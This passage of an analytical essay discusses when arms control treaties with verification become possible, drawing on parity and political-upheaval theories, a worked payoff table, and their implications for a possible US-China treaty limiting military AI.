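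The effect of a crisis depends largely on who suffers. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. A Military Times investigation cited by Tefera and colleagues found that Maven had probably relied on old data that listed the school as a military compound. Almost nine months later, the United States was still resisting binding rules in Geneva. An accident that hurt both the United States and China might have more effect.

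Parity may also explain the timing. Hatz reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence, scoring the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest. The highest scores went to START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers terrible weapons but has many members, scored 19. Miars and colleagues attribute the difference to political symmetry, since each superpower could demand as much access as it gave. They chose the scoring weights themselves during a two-day research event, so small differences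 mean little, but the large gaps suggest that danger alone does not persuade states to accept inspectors.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) puts more weight on political change. Her data include about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when upheaval in one country, such as a new leader or mass protests, makes others less sure of its intentions. A state that expected its rival to cheat may then risk a treaty if the monitoring is strict. A state that trusted its partner may want to put an informal understanding in writing and add light monitoring.

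The invented payoffs below show how this could work. Having no agreement is worth 0. A monitored treaty is worth 4 if the other side intends to comply and −3 if it intends to cheat. An unmonitored understanding is worth 5 or −10 in the same two cases.

| Chance that the other side intends to cheat | Monitored treaty | Unmonitored understanding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.5 | Unmonitored understanding |
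| 20% | 2.6 | 2.0 | Monitored treaty |
| 50% | 0.5 | −2.5 | Monitored treaty |
| 90% | −2.3 | −8.5 | No agreement |

The INF Treaty is an example of the move from 90% towards 50%. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders were serious about limiting their weapons. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. Neither side was confident about the other, but they signed the treaty three months later.

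Tefera and colleagues examined 128 treaties and found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40% of the treaties had no oversight. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. In Vaynman's account, trust is unnecessary, and the account can also explain the agreements of the 1990s, when the collapse of the Soviet Union changed governments across half of Europe.

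American politics since 2025 is a less encouraging example. The change of government made US policy harder to predict. It brought a new AI dialogue with China, but also votes against resolutions on military AI that the previous administration might have supported. Vaynman claims only that upheaval helps on average, so one case cannot refute her.

The explanations based on parity and on acting early imply opposite timing for a treaty. China may not accept limits until it has caught up, which could take years. By then, both countries' armed forces may depend on the models a treaty was supposed to limit.
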